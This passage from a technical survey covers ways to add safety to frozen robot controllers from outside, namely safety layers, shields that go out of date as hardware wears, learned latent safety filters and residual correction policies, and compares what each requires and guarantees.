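Suppose a robot's hand is at position 0.9, a wall is at 1, and the controller outputs a move of 0.3 towards the wall and 0.2 along it. With g = (1, 0), the predicted position is 1.2, so λ is 0.2. The layer shortens the movement towards the wall to 0.1, so the hand stops at the wall, and leaves the 0.2 along it unchanged.

The calculation takes three lines of code and doesn't involve the controller's weights. Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 runs of random actions per task, and they report no violations in simulated tasks where an object had to stay inside a bounded area. Their formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, and the method suits systems where an action's effects appear within one or a few steps.

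Wang and colleagues used this layer as their comparison, and it often made the controllers worse. It lowered success at ball catching from 1.00 to 0.70 for one controller and from 0.97 to 0.60 for the other, and in strict point reaching it lowered the TRPO controller's success from 0.71 to 0.21. They suggest that a linear model is too simple for these tasks.

Another reason may be the form of the model, which predicts that c won't change if the action is zero, even though a thrown ball keeps moving whatever the arm does. The layer is also meant for limits that must hold at every step, whereas several of the robot rules only require something to happen at some point. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well safety layers do the job they were designed for.

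### Shields, and how they go out of date

A shield gives a real guarantee in exchange for more knowledge of the plant. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, describe a common kind. For each state x, the shield works out the set U_s(x) of actions that keep the system safe, and then picks the one closest to the controller's proposal π(x):

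minimise ‖π(x) − u‖ subject to u ∈ U_s(x)

This is called projection. On the toy controller, the safe set at distances up to 0.5 contains all commands of at least 0.8, so projection gives the rule at the start of this section.

To compute U_s(x), the shield needs a model of the plant and a set of safe states. An action is allowed if every next state possible under the model is in that set. Every state in the set must also have at least one allowed action. If these conditions hold, the plant stays safe with any controller, including a black box.

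The guarantee holds only if the model of the car is accurate. The toy circuit that reads the speed is designed for a car that slows by 1 unit per second under full braking. If worn brakes slow the car by only 0.9, the circuit intervenes too late, and the fast car hits the obstacle at a speed of about 0.26. If the engineer changes the formula for the stopping distance from v²/2 to v²/1.8, the car stops in time again.

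Stolz and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. Their shield requires

distance to obstacle − m·v² / (2F) ≥ 0

where m is the mass, F the maximum braking force and v the speed towards the obstacle. They varied the braking force, the acceleration force and the mass, and ran five controllers 100 times in each setting. With the old values still in the shield, collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Once the shield had the new values, the collisions stopped in every setting.

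An updated shield can interfere with the task. Cutting the braking force from 2 to 0.5 makes the braking distance four times as long, so the shield has to intervene more often. Fine-tuning or retraining the controller helped the vehicle reach its goal when its acceleration was strong, but made little difference in many other settings.

The framework updates the shield automatically when another model of the system changes. In the experiment, the simulator supplied the correct values. On a real machine, someone has to measure the wear first, and until then the shield relies on the old values. A shield can allow for a range of braking forces, but a range wide enough for large changes would make it too restrictive.

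### Filters for machines without equations

A robot that works from camera images usually has no equations describing how the objects around it behave. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the equations with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. It then trains a function V to estimate how far from failure the robot can stay from a given state if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V is high enough after the proposed action, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, a fallback controller takes over.

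The world model can be wrong about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a simulated car has to avoid two areas, but the training data never shows it entering one of them. The model predicts that a car driving into that area will jump to a safe place, so the filter approves the action.

Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. They treat strong disagreement as a failure to avoid, like a collision. They tested the filter in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a game in which a person steers the arm to pull blocks from a tower. They set the disagreement threshold so that the filter recognises familiar situations with a chosen probability. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect every unfamiliar situation.

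Learned filters can also misjudge everyday actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) traces this to standard training, in which the network that scores actions learns mostly from the fallback controller's cautious choices. In operation, it has to score the task controller's actions, which were rare in its training data. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) also works without known equations, and the paper describes its safety estimate as a practical one "instead of a formal certificate".

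*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) combines a search like MORTAR's with a fallback, which MORTAR lacks. The paper's filter follows a gradient to find the closest action that it estimates to be safe, and switches to the fallback controller if it finds none.

Some dangers depend on what an object is, rather than where it is. In *HazardArena* (2026), a vision-language model judges whether a robot is about to do something hazardous and, if so, makes it hold still. One judge caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property. When the researchers could fine-tune the robot's own model to refuse, they cut one model's completion rate on unsafe tasks from 0.33 to 0.04, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 0.36.

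### Training a correction for a frozen controller

Filters mostly prevent bad actions. A residual policy is a small second network that learns to improve the actions of a controller that stays frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. Policy Decorator, by Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, treats the original controller as a black box and adds the two outputs:

a = π_base(s) + π_res(s), with each part of π_res(s) between −α and α

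The bound α keeps the new behaviour close to the old, but it also limits what the correction can repair. The toy controller brakes 0.3 too weakly at x = 0.5, so a correction with α = 0.2 could not fix it, however long it was trained.

The second network is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded only when the task succeeds. Its suggestions are random at first, so training uses them only occasionally and otherwise relies on the original controller. The probability of using them then rises steadily to 1. Without these precautions, the robot fails so often on precise tasks that the second network has nothing to learn from.

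Yuan and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks. Without the correction, one type of controller had success rates ranging from 15% for inserting a peg to 78% for opening a door. With the correction, success was nearly perfect on all eight tasks. The movements also stayed smooth, unlike those of controllers trained only by reinforcement learning.

Most of the fine-tuning methods in the comparison did badly, even though they had access to the weights. So outside correction can beat retraining when the network is hard to train further. These controllers were unusually hard to train further because parts of them don't work with ordinary reinforcement learning.

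These gains are much larger than MORTAR's, but MORTAR started with controllers that already mostly worked, and its predictor learned from a fixed set of runs. Policy Decorator can try out its corrections as it learns, often for millions of steps. On a task where two robot arms hand over an object, it reached an 80% success rate after about 4 million steps, compared with about 16 million for a method that fine-tunes the network directly.

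Training the correction requires a success signal from the environment and a controller that already makes some progress on the task. The reward doesn't account for safety, so the correction could learn to succeed in a dangerous way unless the engineer adds a penalty for unsafe behavior.

Later work uses the same design with different levels of access:

- The correction in *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) also receives the original controller's proposed action as an input. It doesn't depend on how that controller was built or trained.
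- *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) trains bounded corrections for a large robot model on a real robot. The correction has its own way of reading instructions and queries the original model only for its actions.
- The correction in *VLaRL* (2026) reads the robot model's internal representation, so it wouldn't work with a sealed model even though the weights stay frozen.
- *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trains the correction in simulation and moves it to a real robot without further training. To do this, the researchers train a second robot model for the simulator, which a customer with only a sealed model may be unable to do.

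Training on the real robot avoids any mismatch with a simulator, but it is expensive and raises safety concerns, because the robot learns partly by failing.

| Outside correction | What the engineer needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A known safe command for each sensor reading | Every command obeys the rule |
| MORTAR | Thousands of runs with noisy actions, and a robustness score | Nothing |
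| REGUARD | The controller's environment, and other methods that do better | Nothing about new conditions |
| Safety layer | Recorded steps with varied actions, and measurable limits | The limits hold if the linear model is accurate |
| Shield | A sound model of the plant, and a set of states it can stay in | Safety with any controller, while the model is right |
| Learned filter | Recorded runs with labelled failures | No formal proof of safety |
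| Residual policy | A training environment with a success signal | Only that each change is small |

### What remains wrong

None of these methods removes the fault, so the weak braking returns if someone bypasses the circuit. The correction can also fail together with the controller. If both read the same distance sensor and it reports 0.9 when the obstacle is at 0.4, the braking rule never applies.

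*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) points out that a controller with no information about the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action. Suppose a robot's controller always drives straight towards its goal, and a wall is in the way. The filter stops the robot in front of the wall. The controller then receives the same input and gives the same command, so the robot stays safely in place and never reaches its goal.

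The usual remedy is to train the controller with the filter in place, so that it learns to avoid interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to the loss that rewards actions close to the filtered ones. Keeping the corrections small also makes the filter more accurate, because its linear approximation gets worse as they grow. But this remedy requires control over how the controller is trained. An engineer with a sealed unit has to either accept the interventions or give the filter to the supplier and ask for a controller trained with it.

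An outside correction also has to run for as long as the machine does. Lv and colleagues consider shields well suited to obstacles that soon disappear. For an obstacle that stays, they argue that a single certified repair is better because the overhead of repeated interventions adds up. How much this matters depends on the correction. The braking rule requires only one comparison, while a filter that runs a world model at every step may need its own computer.

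Timing also limits what a correction can achieve. Once a machine is in the losing set, no replacement action can save it, so a filter has to detect the danger before the machine gets there. For the fast car, the circuit that reads the speed does this, but the simple braking rule doesn't.

Every intervention also leaves a record of the input, the action the controller proposed, and the action that replaced it. If the replacement worked, this record is a corrected example that can be used for retraining. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* applies this idea by collecting successful runs of the corrected robot and retraining the main model on them, without new human demonstrations.
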